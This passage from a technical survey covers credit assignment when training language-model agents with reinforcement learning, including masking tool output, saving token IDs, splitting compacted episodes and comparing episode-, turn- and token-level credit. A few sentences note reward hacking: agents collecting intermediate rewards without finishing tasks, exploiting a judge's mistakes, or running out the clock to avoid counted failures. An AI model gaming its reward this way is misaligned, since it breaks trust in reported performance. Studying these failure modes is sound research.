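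The Qwen team reports that training agents in the simulator produced larger gains than training in real environments alone. This suggests that simulated practice can help, perhaps because it exposes agents to rare problems. The result doesn't show that differences between simulated branches are accurate enough to assign credit to individual actions, which is a more demanding use of the simulator.

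### Asking a model what would have happened

The substitute that needs the fewest resources is to show a language model the finished episode and ask it which turns mattered. Zhang describes a method called HCAPO, in which a model reads the complete episode and writes alternative continuations for each turn. HCAPO never runs these continuations, so the credit it assigns depends on the model's judgment of what is plausible. Giving the model the outcome doesn't help it tell a good decision from a lucky one, and can make its judgment worse, as the experiment on lessons from chance failures showed.

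CCPO treats each turn like a treatment in a medical study and tries to estimate its effect on the outcome. Its formal result depends on an assumed causal model and on the assumption that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The stuck server shows what can go wrong when such a factor exists, and even a complete transcript of the conversation may not record it.

C3 compares an episode's reward with the reward it would have received with a different action at one turn. Zhang says that a model generally estimates the second reward without running the alternative, but Matteson describes C3 as an exact method that restores each decision point from its text and replays it. Replaying from text is nearly exact for a team of language models that only exchange messages, since the messages are almost the whole state. If one of the models has changed a database, neither version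 recovers what would have happened.

A trainer can test any of these substitutes by comparing it with restored branches on a small sample, as Zhang recommends. For example, the trainer could pick 100 turns from different episodes and, from each, run eight branches with the original action and eight with an alternative. With 15 turns remaining on average, this takes 24,000 turns, or about 16 minutes on 50 sandboxes at two seconds a turn. Each measured difference would have a standard error of up to 0.25, so the trainer should look at how well the substitute agrees with the branches across all 100 turns, not at individual cases. Repeating some of the comparisons with identical settings would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

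## Building training data from episodes with many generations

After estimating the credit for each part of an episode, a trainer still has to attach it to the right tokens. This is easy for a written answer, whose training record is one prompt, one generation and one reward. An agent's episode may contain dozens of generations, with tool replies between them and a history that the surrounding software shortens or rewrites. Mistakes in turning such an episode into training records rarely produce an error message, so training continues with updates that no longer follow the policy gradient.

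### Masking tool output

The policy gradient includes only tokens that the model chose. A trainer therefore needs a loss mask, which is 1 for each token the model wrote and 0 for tool replies, user messages and other outside text. Without the mask, each attempt adds an extra term to the update:

$$\hat A_i\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{outside text}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid h_u)$$

This term trains the model to predict the search results it received if the attempt succeeded, and makes the same text less likely if the attempt failed. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that the model learns to generate outside content instead of when and how to search. Such a model may start to invent search results.

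The extra term can easily outweigh the rest. If a search agent writes 2,000 tokens and reads 8,000, four fifths of the per-token terms come from text it didn't write. The model also assigned many of those tokens a low probability, and unlikely tokens tend to produce larger gradients.

*Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the mask made training more stable and produced better models. *ZeroSearch* (2025) repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The average score on seven question-answering datasets was 36.1 with the mask and 34.5 without it, and the reward during training was much lower without it. The mask added 1.8 to 2.8 points on five of the datasets. On the other two, the reported scores are identical to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

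The mask can help even when the policy generated the masked tokens. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own "search results" from memory, and masking them improved performance. Leaving these tokens out biases the gradient, because they are the policy's actions, but it probably also removes a lot of noise.

The trainer also has to apply the mask when counting tokens. The original GRPO objective sums the per-token terms for each attempt and divides by the attempt's length. If that length includes tool output, an attempt in which the agent writes 1,000 tokens and reads 9,000 gets a tenth of its proper weight, so attempts with more tool output have less effect on training.

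### Keeping the tokens the model chose

A model outputs a sequence of token identifiers, integers that stand for entries in its vocabulary. Most agent software exchanges text instead, so a trainer who saves only the text has to tokenize it again. The same text can often be divided in several ways, so the new tokens can differ from the original ones. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a model writes the word "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer later splits it into "HAV" and "ING". The trainer then adjusts the probabilities of two tokens the model never chose.

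vLLM, which develops a widely used program for running language models, describes two other causes. Agent software converts a tool call from text into a data object and later back into text, which can change the spacing. It may even repair invalid syntax, so the training data hides the model's mistake and the model doesn't learn to avoid it. Different programs may also use different chat templates, the rules for marking where each message begins and ends.

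The usual probability ratio can't correct these errors, because the model never sampled "HAV". The solution is to save the token IDs of both the prompt and the output at every model call. vLLM has been able to return both since version 0.10.2. LMSYS (2026) uses the term "token-in-token-out" for the principle that the trainer should evaluate exactly the tokens the model received and generated.

Training can start normally and then suddenly collapse. He and Xie trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Without the original tokens, the reward rose about as usual at first, but training collapsed before step 50. A trainer can look for the problem earlier by recomputing the token probabilities of a fresh batch before updating the model. The ratio of each token's recomputed probability to its recorded one should be close to 1. If the recomputed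 probability is almost zero, the record probably contains the wrong token or the generation and training programs disagree numerically.

The software may tokenize a model's output differently when it builds the next prompt, so saving the output alone isn't enough. The trainer can join two model calls into one record only if the second prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the first call. Otherwise each call needs its own record. In the coding-agent training described in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), 36% of episodes remained a single record, and the average episode produced 2.4 records. Retokenization, summaries and sub-agents all contributed to the splitting.

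### Episodes whose history changes

A long episode can exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Agents often handle this by compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary, though some drop the oldest turns instead. Some chat templates also remove the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new turn begins.

Joining all the generations into one transcript is then wrong, because the trainer would compute the probability of a late token from text the model could no longer see when it chose that token. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) calls splitting such episodes a correctness requirement. It concerns supervised training, where a model imitates recorded examples, but reinforcement learning needs the same split. The paper's 3,173 episodes contained 509 context resets and therefore produced 3,682 separate training conversations.

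A new record should start wherever the earlier part of the prompt changes. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) calls the stretch between two such changes a segment. In *ReSum* (2025), an episode with *K* summaries produces *K* + 1 segments. If the template removes old reasoning at every turn, each turn may need its own record.

All the records of an episode share its final reward. The policy gradient from the first section still holds, because it needs only the probability of each token given the prompt the model saw. If the model being trained wrote the summary, the summary's tokens are also actions and belong in the loss. If a separate, fixed model wrote it, the trainer should mask those tokens like any other tool output.

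Summary writing is worth training because a summary determines what the agent knows afterwards. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept the same coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% with the worst summarizer to 55.5% with the best. But *RECAP* (2026) points out that the final reward is a noisy measure of any one summary's quality. An agent may make an unrelated mistake after a good summary, or recover from a bad one by rereading the files.

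### When one episode becomes five records

Splitting an episode creates a new problem if the training program treats each record as a separate attempt. If one of the two correct attempts in the earlier group of eight is split into five records and the other attempts have one each, the group has 12 records, six of them with a reward of 1. The table shows the total credit for each attempt, which is the credit of one record times the number of records.

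| How the trainer counts | Split correct attempt | Other correct attempt | Each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| By episode | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Baseline by episode, records weighted equally | +3.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Baseline by record, records weighted equally | +2.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

With equal record weights, the split attempt counts five times. If the trainer also averages rewards over records, the baseline rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which doubles the penalty for every wrong attempt. Neither effect depends on how well the agent acted. If split episodes usually succeed, training reinforces everything in them too strongly, including summarizing, and if they usually fail, it discourages summarizing too strongly. A possible sign of this problem is that the number of summaries per episode keeps drifting without any gain in success.

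*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) corrects the baseline by calculating the group's mean and standard deviation from one reward per episode, then copying the resulting advantage to all of the episode's records. The trainer can average the loss over all the model's tokens in the batch, so that a token has the same weight wherever the episode is cut. Alternatively, it can give every episode the same total weight and divide that weight among the episode's records in proportion to their length.

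*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUPO, a method of this kind that is often used for comparison. SUPO trains tool use and summaries together and gives every record in an episode the same advantage. In a function-calling experiment, it beat GRPO by 3.2 percentage points, but a version that computed the advantage over records instead of episodes did 2.4 points worse than GRPO.

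CompactionRL provides further evidence. Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on programming tasks. They tested it on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
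| CompactionRL without averaging over tokens | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without the distance correction | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL without training on summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |

Weighting records instead of tokens removed almost all of the gain. The number of records only partly explains this, because summaries are also much shorter than other records. When records have equal weight, each token in a 1,000-token summary counts 20 times as much as a token in a 20,000-token stretch of work. The figures are averages over three evaluations, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

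CompactionRL needs the distance correction because, like PPO, it uses a critic and generalized advantage estimation, which gives less weight to value changes that come many tokens later. If the trainer puts the final reward at the end of every record, the reward seems to arrive soon after the first summary, even though the agent may have worked for another 50,000 tokens. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantages in a record by $(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$, where *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote in later records. They describe this as an approximation. It discounts the final reward correctly, but it also shrinks the credit from value changes within the record. The exact formula would not change that credit.

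*Traverse* (2026) avoids the weighting problem by training only on the last segment of each episode. This also avoids rewarding a misleading early search that the agent later discarded. But the summaries and early searches in long episodes get no direct training.

### Results of training with shortened histories

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let an agent open a branch for a subtask and return with a short message about the result. The software then removes the branch's other text from the main history. Their training method, FoldGRPO, computes each token's probability from this folded history and adds penalties for poor use of branches. They compared it with other ways to train and run the same 36-billion-parameter model:

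| Training and history | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, full history of up to 327,000 tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| GRPO, summaries | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, folding | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| FoldGRPO, folding | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The folding agent never had more than about 33,000 tokens in its context, so matching an agent that keeps its full history is already useful. FoldGRPO solved eight more tasks than GRPO with folding on each benchmark, out of 150 research questions and 500 software problems. That difference is too small to be sure that the penalties help.

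The penalties affect only successful episodes. Sun and colleagues add the penalty to the episode's reward of 0 or 1, limit the sum to between 0 and 1, and then subtract the group mean. In a failed episode, the sum is zero with or without a penalty. A token gets a penalty of −1 when the agent does too much work in the main history or makes a failed tool call. In a successful episode, this reduces the sum to zero, so the token gets the same credit as if the episode had failed.

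Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a coding agent to decide when to summarize. They first had it imitate episodes in which a stronger model had corrected its summaries and the actions that followed. They then used GRPO with the final test result as the only reward. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after imitation and to 39.6% after reinforcement learning. When they ignored the trained agent's requests to summarize, its success rate fell, so the summaries help this agent. But the main comparison doesn't include an agent trained with the same reinforcement learning and no summaries, so some of the 7.4-point gain from reinforcement learning may come from more programming practice.

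Summaries can also make an agent worse. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that SUPO raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from GRPO's 33.3% to 36.9% with a 32-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 34.3% to 27.2% with a smaller model on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

Their own method has the model cite the most important turns in each summary, then compares the citations across the group of attempts. A turn gets extra credit if successful attempts cite it and failed ones don't, and an extra penalty if only failed attempts repeatedly cite it. The method scored 47.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 39.2% on GAIA. With randomly chosen citations, it scored 38.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, so the model's choice of turns seems to matter. However, the BrowseComp-Plus test set has only 83 questions, so the difference is about seven questions.

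### One reward for several agents

An agent may also delegate work to sub-agents, which have their own prompts and often run at the same time. Their texts don't form a single history, so each sub-agent needs at least one record of its own. The context-folding agent is a simple case, since its branches act like sub-agents that run one after another.

If the sub-agents are copies of the model in training, their tokens are actions of the policy, and their records share the final reward. If they are fixed models, their messages are part of the environment, and the trainer masks them. A trainer can also freeze the sub-agents deliberately, which makes the main agent's environment more stable, but then the sub-agents don't learn. Using sub-agents also brings back the weighting problem. If all records have equal weight, an attempt that starts ten sub-agents counts for far more than one that uses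 none.

Sharing the reward is correct on average but very noisy. If three sub-agents search for evidence and only one finds it, all three get the same credit. Zhang adds that a message from one agent changes what another does next. One way to measure an agent's contribution is therefore to rerun the task with different messages or different combinations of agents.

Some methods divide the reward with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. Suppose the main agent succeeds 20% of the time alone, 60% with sub-agent A, 50% with sub-agent B and 70% with both. Adding A raises the success rate by 40 points if it joins first and by 20 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 30 points. B's share is the average of 30 and 10, or 20 points. The two shares add up to the 50-point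 gain from using both sub-agents.

If the trainer instead removed one sub-agent at a time from the full team, A would get 20 points and B only 10, because each can partly replace the other. But computing exact Shapley values requires the success rate of every combination of sub-agents. Ten sub-agents have 1,024 combinations, and the trainer has to run each one several times from the same starting state.

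*SeeUPO* (2026) treats each turn of a single agent as a separate virtual agent. It updates the turns from last to first, so each turn learns after the later ones have improved. With separate agents, this order leads to the best joint policy. But a language model's turns normally share one set of parameters, so updating the last turn also changes the others, and that result may hold only approximately.

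### Old samples and mismatched probabilities

Training data should come from the current policy, but this is especially hard to achieve for agents. Their episodes take very different amounts of time, and waiting for the slowest one would leave hardware idle, so trainers often update the model while some episodes are still running. Sun and colleagues accept data that is up to five update steps old. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing the model's parameters mid-episode, so later tokens come from a newer version.

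The same parameters can produce different probabilities in generation and training, because developers usually use a separate program for each and the two perform the calculations differently. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the generating program and 0 in the training program. Developers then unknowingly train on data from a slightly different policy. The problem can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token. Cursor records which subnetworks process each token during generation and uses the same ones in training.

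The probability ratio can correct for both problems only if it divides by μ, the probability with which the generating program actually chose the token:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

The trainer should save μ during generation. Recomputing it later with the training program would hide any difference between the two programs.

For a complete episode, the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel. But small differences compound over a long episode. If every token's ratio is 1.001, the product is about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens, compared with 1.22 over a 200-token turn.

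Real token ratios lie on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel, but their product over a long episode can still be far from 1. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 10,000 tokens, about 84% of episodes would have a ratio below 1, while a few would have very large ones. A batch of these episodes would be about as informative as a fresh batch 2% of its size. For turns of 200 tokens, the equivalent fresh batch would be 92% of the size.

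Training methods therefore use ratios that cover less text, or average them. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios in an answer:

$$s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\rho_t\Big)^{1/n}$$

The table uses the same example, a ratio of 1.001 for each of 10,000 tokens in turns of 200.

| Ratio | Value in the example | What it corrects |
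|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.001 | The choice of one token, but not the chance of reaching that point |
| Turn | 1.22 | The choice of a whole message, but not the chance of reaching that turn |
| Episode | About 22,000 | Everything, with enormous variance |
| GSPO's geometric mean | 1.001 | Nothing exactly; it measures the average change per token |

The token ratio is a good approximation as long as the two policies are close. The turn ratio fits methods that treat a message as one action, but long messages can make it unstable too. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 excludes a ratio of 1.22, while a token ratio of 1.001 is well inside it. GSPO's ratio stays moderate for any length, so a trainer can use it to clip an entire answer whose probability has changed too much, but it leaves some bias because it isn't the exact correction.

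With compaction, the ratio is meaningful only if both probabilities are computed with the prompt that the model saw at the time. *Glasseek* (2026) therefore computes a separate GSPO ratio for each stretch between summaries, using the prompt recorded for that stretch. It also adjusts the advantages by length so that splitting an episode doesn't increase its weight.

The ratio can't correct every mismatch. If the training program gives a sampled token a probability near zero, the ratio is near zero and the token has almost no effect. If the training program gives the token a much higher probability than the sampling program did, the ratio is huge and that one token can dominate the update. Capping the ratio limits this effect but adds some bias, so it's better to keep the data recent and the two programs consistent.

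### Episodes that run out of time

Trainers limit the number of turns or tokens in an episode to control costs. An agent that reaches the limit may have been stuck, or it may have been one step from success. Recording both cases as wrong answers teaches the agent to avoid long attempts, even on tasks that need them. Typically, episodes then become shorter and the agent succeeds less often on difficult tasks.

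If the agent will also face the time limit used in training when it is deployed, running out of time is a real failure and should score zero. The agent then needs to see how much of its budget remains, because that affects whether a long search is worth starting. If the limit exists only to save training time, a zero is misleading, and a trainer with a critic can instead use the critic's predicted value at the cutoff. For example, an episode that stops with a 60% chance of success would count as 0.6, provided the critic is accurate there.

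GRPO has no critic, so trainers often leave unfinished attempts out of the update. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, three are wrong and three reach the limit before finishing. If the trainer scores the unfinished attempts as zero, correct attempts get +0.75 and the rest get −0.25. If the trainer drops them from the group, the baseline rises to 0.40, so correct attempts get +0.60, wrong ones get −0.40 and unfinished ones get nothing. An agent that is about to fail then does better by continuing until it reaches the limit. Training therefore rewards a high success rate among finished attempts, which can rise without the agent solving more tasks.

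Dropping unfinished attempts from training has had mixed results. SUPO drops attempts that reach the limit on steps or summaries without an answer. In the function-calling experiment, it beat GRPO by 3.2 percentage points with this rule and 0.8 without it. Cursor saw no benefit in small-scale tests and kept unfinished attempts in training. It also cites earlier work in which dropping them made outputs grow too quickly. The benefit may depend on how often unfinished attempts would have succeeded if allowed to continue, which a trainer can check by continuing a sample of them. The trainer should also record why each episode ended, since a crashed server can look like an agent that ran out of time.

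## Choosing between credit for the episode, the turn and the token

With sound training records, a trainer still has to decide how finely to divide the credit. GRPO gives one number to every token in an episode, while other methods give each turn or each token its own. Zhang lists typical sizes for the tasks on which researchers compare these choices:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
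| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |

Most of the experiments in this section use ALFWorld, WebShop or small puzzle games. Their episodes contain no more text than a long mathematics solution, so the results may not carry over to software tasks, whose episodes can be more than ten times as long.

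### How noise grows with the number of turns

Zhang claims that with 100 turns and a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single written answer. Later in the same survey, Zhang contradicts this by saying that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general.

A short calculation supports the later statement. Write $u_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ for the direction that makes the message at turn *t* more likely. With whole-episode credit, one episode contributes the update $g=(R-b)\sum_t u_t$, and its average squared size is

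$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2=\sum_t\sum_s\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,u_t\cdot u_s\big]$$

The noise is this quantity minus the squared length of the true gradient. It depends on the baseline, on the size of each $u_t$, and on how the directions from different turns line up. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and *b* = ½, so that $(R-b)^2$ is always ¼. Each $u_t$ averages to zero whatever happened before it, so the products of different turns average to zero too, and

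$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2=\tfrac14\sum_t\mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2$$

If all the $u_t$ have the same size, the total for 100 turns is 100 times the total for one turn, which is presumably where the claimed factor comes from. But this total covers 100 actions, and the noise in the credit for any one of them hasn't grown. The total is also a variance, so the typical error of the whole update is only 10 times larger. Turns also have no special role in the formula, and a solution of 30,000 tokens contains as many sampled tokens as 100 turns of 300 tokens.

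Length matters mainly because each action may have less influence. Without discounting, the variances of the advantages and luck terms add up to the variance of the reward, which is at most ¼. If 100 turns matter equally and there is no luck, each accounts for 1% of the variance, and a typical advantage is 0.05. But turns rarely matter equally, and they share the model's parameters. The table shows how much this changes the noise for an agent that makes 100 two-way choices and succeeds half the time:

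| What decides success | How the agent chooses | Typical error of one episode's update, relative to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | Evenly at every turn | 10 |
| One turn | Evenly at that turn, 99% one way elsewhere | 2 |
| The majority of the 100 choices | Evenly, with a separate parameter for each turn | 12.5 |
| The majority of the 100 choices | Evenly, with one parameter for all turns | 0.8 |

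Routine turns add little noise because the policy is already nearly deterministic on them. A habit that the agent uses at every turn, such as reading an error message before trying again, is also easy to learn, because a 100-turn episode provides 100 pieces of evidence about it. Other habits apply to only one situation, so the number of turns alone doesn't determine how noisy training will be.

### The case for one reward per episode

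The strongest argument for whole-episode reward is that it adds no bias of its own. If the final reward measures what the trainer wants, the estimated policy gradient points toward it on average, and more attempts reduce the error. By contrast, a critic can make the same error on every attempt, and a reward for intermediate steps can teach the agent to collect that reward without finishing the task. Whole-episode reward also doesn't require a second model or restoring the environment to an earlier state.

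It also works in practice. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science experiments. The GRPO agents learned only from success or failure at the end of the episode. GiGPO adds comparisons between actions taken from the same state, and AdaStep refines GiGPO.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | AdaStep |
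|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 9.6% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 5.3% | 38.8% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 19.8% | 20.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 24.0% | 77.6% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 2.0% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 14.6% | 43.0% | 46.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 14.8% | 80.5% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
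| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 7.8% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

Outcome reward alone produced most of the improvement in nearly every row. Finer credit usually improved results further, but GiGPO and GRPO tied on ALFWorld with the smallest model. Using a critic was sometimes worse than using none. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO reached 43.2% on ALFWorld, about half of GRPO's success rate. Outcome reward has also worked on longer tasks, such as those of the AutoCompact coding agent.

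Whole-episode reward gives GRPO no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. With eight attempts per group, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time fails them all in 92% of groups. Using the same outcomes to assign credit to turns or tokens doesn't help, because none of the attempts succeeded. The trainer needs easier tasks or a separate reward for partial progress.

The claim that whole-episode credit is right on average also assumes that the trainer uses each batch for only one update. The credit for a late turn differs from its true advantage by $V(s_t)-V(s_0)$. For example, if an agent succeeds 40% of the time from the start but 90% of the time from its current state, almost anything it does next will get positive credit. This difference cancels out in the ordinary policy gradient. But *SeeUPO* shows that it does not cancel in PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO uses, so GRPO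 has no general guarantee that each update improves the policy.

### Collapse into repeated reasoning

The best-known evidence against whole-episode credit comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues' *RAGEN* (2025). They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on three simple games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, with at most five turns per episode. The games differ in whether they have several turns and whether chance plays a part:

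| Game | Several turns | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit: choose between two uncertain payoffs | No | Yes | GRPO and PPO both collapsed, PPO later |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | Yes | No | GRPO and PPO both collapsed, PPO later |
| Frozen Lake: cross ice on which moves can go astray | Yes | Yes | GRPO was more stable than PPO |

On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved and then got worse. Their reasoning was varied at first but later settled into the same few phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap" and suggest that training amplifies shortcuts that happened to earn a reward. The spread of rewards within a group often falls before performance does. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. A trainer who watches the spread can stop or adjust a run early.

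Zhang attributes the echo trap to whole-episode credit, arguing that the gradient is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The experiments don't isolate that cause. The Bandit task has a single turn, so episode credit and turn credit are the same, yet training still collapsed. PPO also collapsed, even though its critic gives each token its own credit.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy that also leaves credit within an episode unchanged. They trained only on the prompts whose attempts earned the most varied rewards, since a group of nearly identical attempts provides little training signal. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. This suggests that a lack of variety contributed at least as much to the collapse as coarse credit did.

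The experiments give better support for finer credit for reasoning. In Sokoban, the average length of the model's reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Some episodes earned high rewards even though the reasoning was incoherent or described the board wrongly. A reward for the final result is the same whether the model followed a sound plan or succeeded by trial and error. Still, agents trained without written reasoning often did as well on Sokoban, so some of the lost text may have been useless.

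Frozen Lake also shows when a critic is risky. Wang and colleagues think PPO was less stable there because chance makes the value of a position hard to learn. A critic has to predict an average over many possible futures from the few it was trained on, whereas GRPO only compares results.

### Critics for whole turns

A critic can be easier to train if it estimates value only between turns. ArCHer, Zhou and colleagues' method from the first section, trains such a critic on stored episodes and uses its advantages to reward newly written messages. For each recorded message, the trainer moves *Q*(*s*,*a*) toward the reward received plus the predicted value after the environment's reply. Old episodes remain useful because the critic learns what follows a given message, whichever version of the policy wrote it. However, each prediction depends on the next one, so errors about late states spread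 to earlier turns. Zhang reports that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, ArCHer learned effective multi-turn behavior but PPO with whole-episode rewards did not.

AgentPRM trains a process reward model for agents by learning the value of each turn from the predicted value of the next. It uses generalized advantage estimation to combine the differences between successive predictions. Math-Shepherd labels a step by finishing the solution several times, which would require an agent to repeat its tool calls each time. According to Zhang, AgentPRM's method took about one eighth as many samples as labeling by continuations.

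*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts PPO in a similar way. Its critic predicts a value at the end of each tool reply, just before the model responds. The credit for the whole message is the change in value from one such point to the next, plus later changes at decreasing weight. Clipping also applies to the whole message. The method takes no more computation than ordinary PPO, because the model and the critic still process the same text.

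Assigning credit by turn makes discounting practical. Li and colleagues found that γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well. Over ten turns, a γ of 0.99 reduces the final reward to 90% of its value, so early turns still receive most of it. Applied to each of 5,000 tokens, the same γ would reduce the reward to about 10⁻²² of its value. Li and colleagues therefore had to set γ and λ to 1 in the token-level version, which keeps all the noise from later turns.

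The table shows average rewards. Each environment has its own scale:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

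The clearest benefit came from having a critic, since PPO kept working in three settings where GRPO collapsed. Turn-level credit also helped noticeably on Sokoban. On WebShop the differences were only 0.01 to 0.03, and Li and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, so chance could explain them. The methods also differ in more than how they assign credit. The turn-level version uses a different λ and clips whole messages, and on WebShop both versions of PPO saw 16 times as many different tasks in each batch as GRPO did.

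Li and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from collapsing on WebShop by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and using more varied tasks. Only using more varied tasks helped, and it delayed the collapse rather than preventing it. Their conclusion that whole-episode credit is a fundamental problem in multi-turn tasks seems too strong, since GRPO trained successfully on WebShop both in RAGEN and in the AdaStep experiments.

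### Rewards for individual turns

A critic spreads information from the final outcome back to earlier turns. A trainer can add new information by rewarding the turns themselves, for example when a search finds a page with the correct answer. Turn rewards help most when final successes are rare. But if the trainer just adds them to the final reward, the total doesn't show which turn earned them.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) compares credit for the episode with credit for the turn in a search task with at most two turns. Its baselines give the whole episode a single advantage, while its method, MT-GRPO, calculates advantages for each turn.

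Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question. In each, it searches once and then answers. Two searches find the right page, but only one of those attempts ends with the right answer, and the other two attempts fail at both steps. The table shows the credit in the attempt that found the page and then answered wrongly:

| Method | Search | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | −0.25 | −0.25 |
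| Both rewards added for the whole episode | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Separate credit for each turn | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the search gets +0.50 for beating the average search and −0.25 for the failed outcome, while the answer gets only the −0.25. This is the only row that gives the good search positive credit and the wrong answer negative credit. Adding the rewards for the whole episode reinforces the wrong answer.

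The turn reward still needs a reliable check. A program can confirm that a page contains an answer, but it can't easily assess whether a plan is sensible. Zhang describes a hybrid design that uses programs where they work and a judge for the remaining turns, but the agent can then exploit the judge's mistakes.

### How much to trust a comparison between steps

GiGPO gives its step comparisons the same weight in every state, but two agents can take the same action and get very different results because of what they do later. In one AdaStep example, two shopping agents correctly select the "three meat" flavor on the same page. One finishes the purchase in 8 steps, while the other browses more pages and needs 23. Because of discounting, GiGPO gives the same click a credit of +3.33 in the shorter attempt and −1.51 in the longer one.

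AdaStep calculates a separate weight *w* for each state. If $A_S$ is GiGPO's step credit before any division by the standard deviation and *A*\* is the true advantage, the best weight minimizes the average of $(wA_S-A^*)^2$. The solution is

$$w=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_SA^*]}{\mathbb{E}[A_S^2]}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}$$

Here *R* is the return from state *s*. The second form assumes that the returns in a group are independent. The weight is the share of the variance in *R* that comes from the choice of action. In the two-tool example, the choice of tool explains 6% of the variance, so the step credit would get a weight of 0.06. In the shopping example, AdaStep's combined credit for the click is +1.07 in the shorter attempt and +0.35 in the longer one.

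The weight multiplies every step credit in a state by the same factor, so it can't make the comparison between two actions in that state less noisy. It helps by reducing the influence of unreliable comparisons relative to the whole-episode credit and to comparisons in other states.

Estimating the weight requires at least two different actions from the same state, each with at least two results. Many states don't have these, so AdaStep gives them a default weight of 1, as GiGPO does. With the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, success was 82.4% with this default, 80.1% with a default of 0, and 77.0% with the average of the estimated weights. GiGPO scored 77.6%. Changing the default therefore lowered success by up to 5.4 points, about as much as AdaStep's whole reported improvement over GiGPO of 4.8 points.

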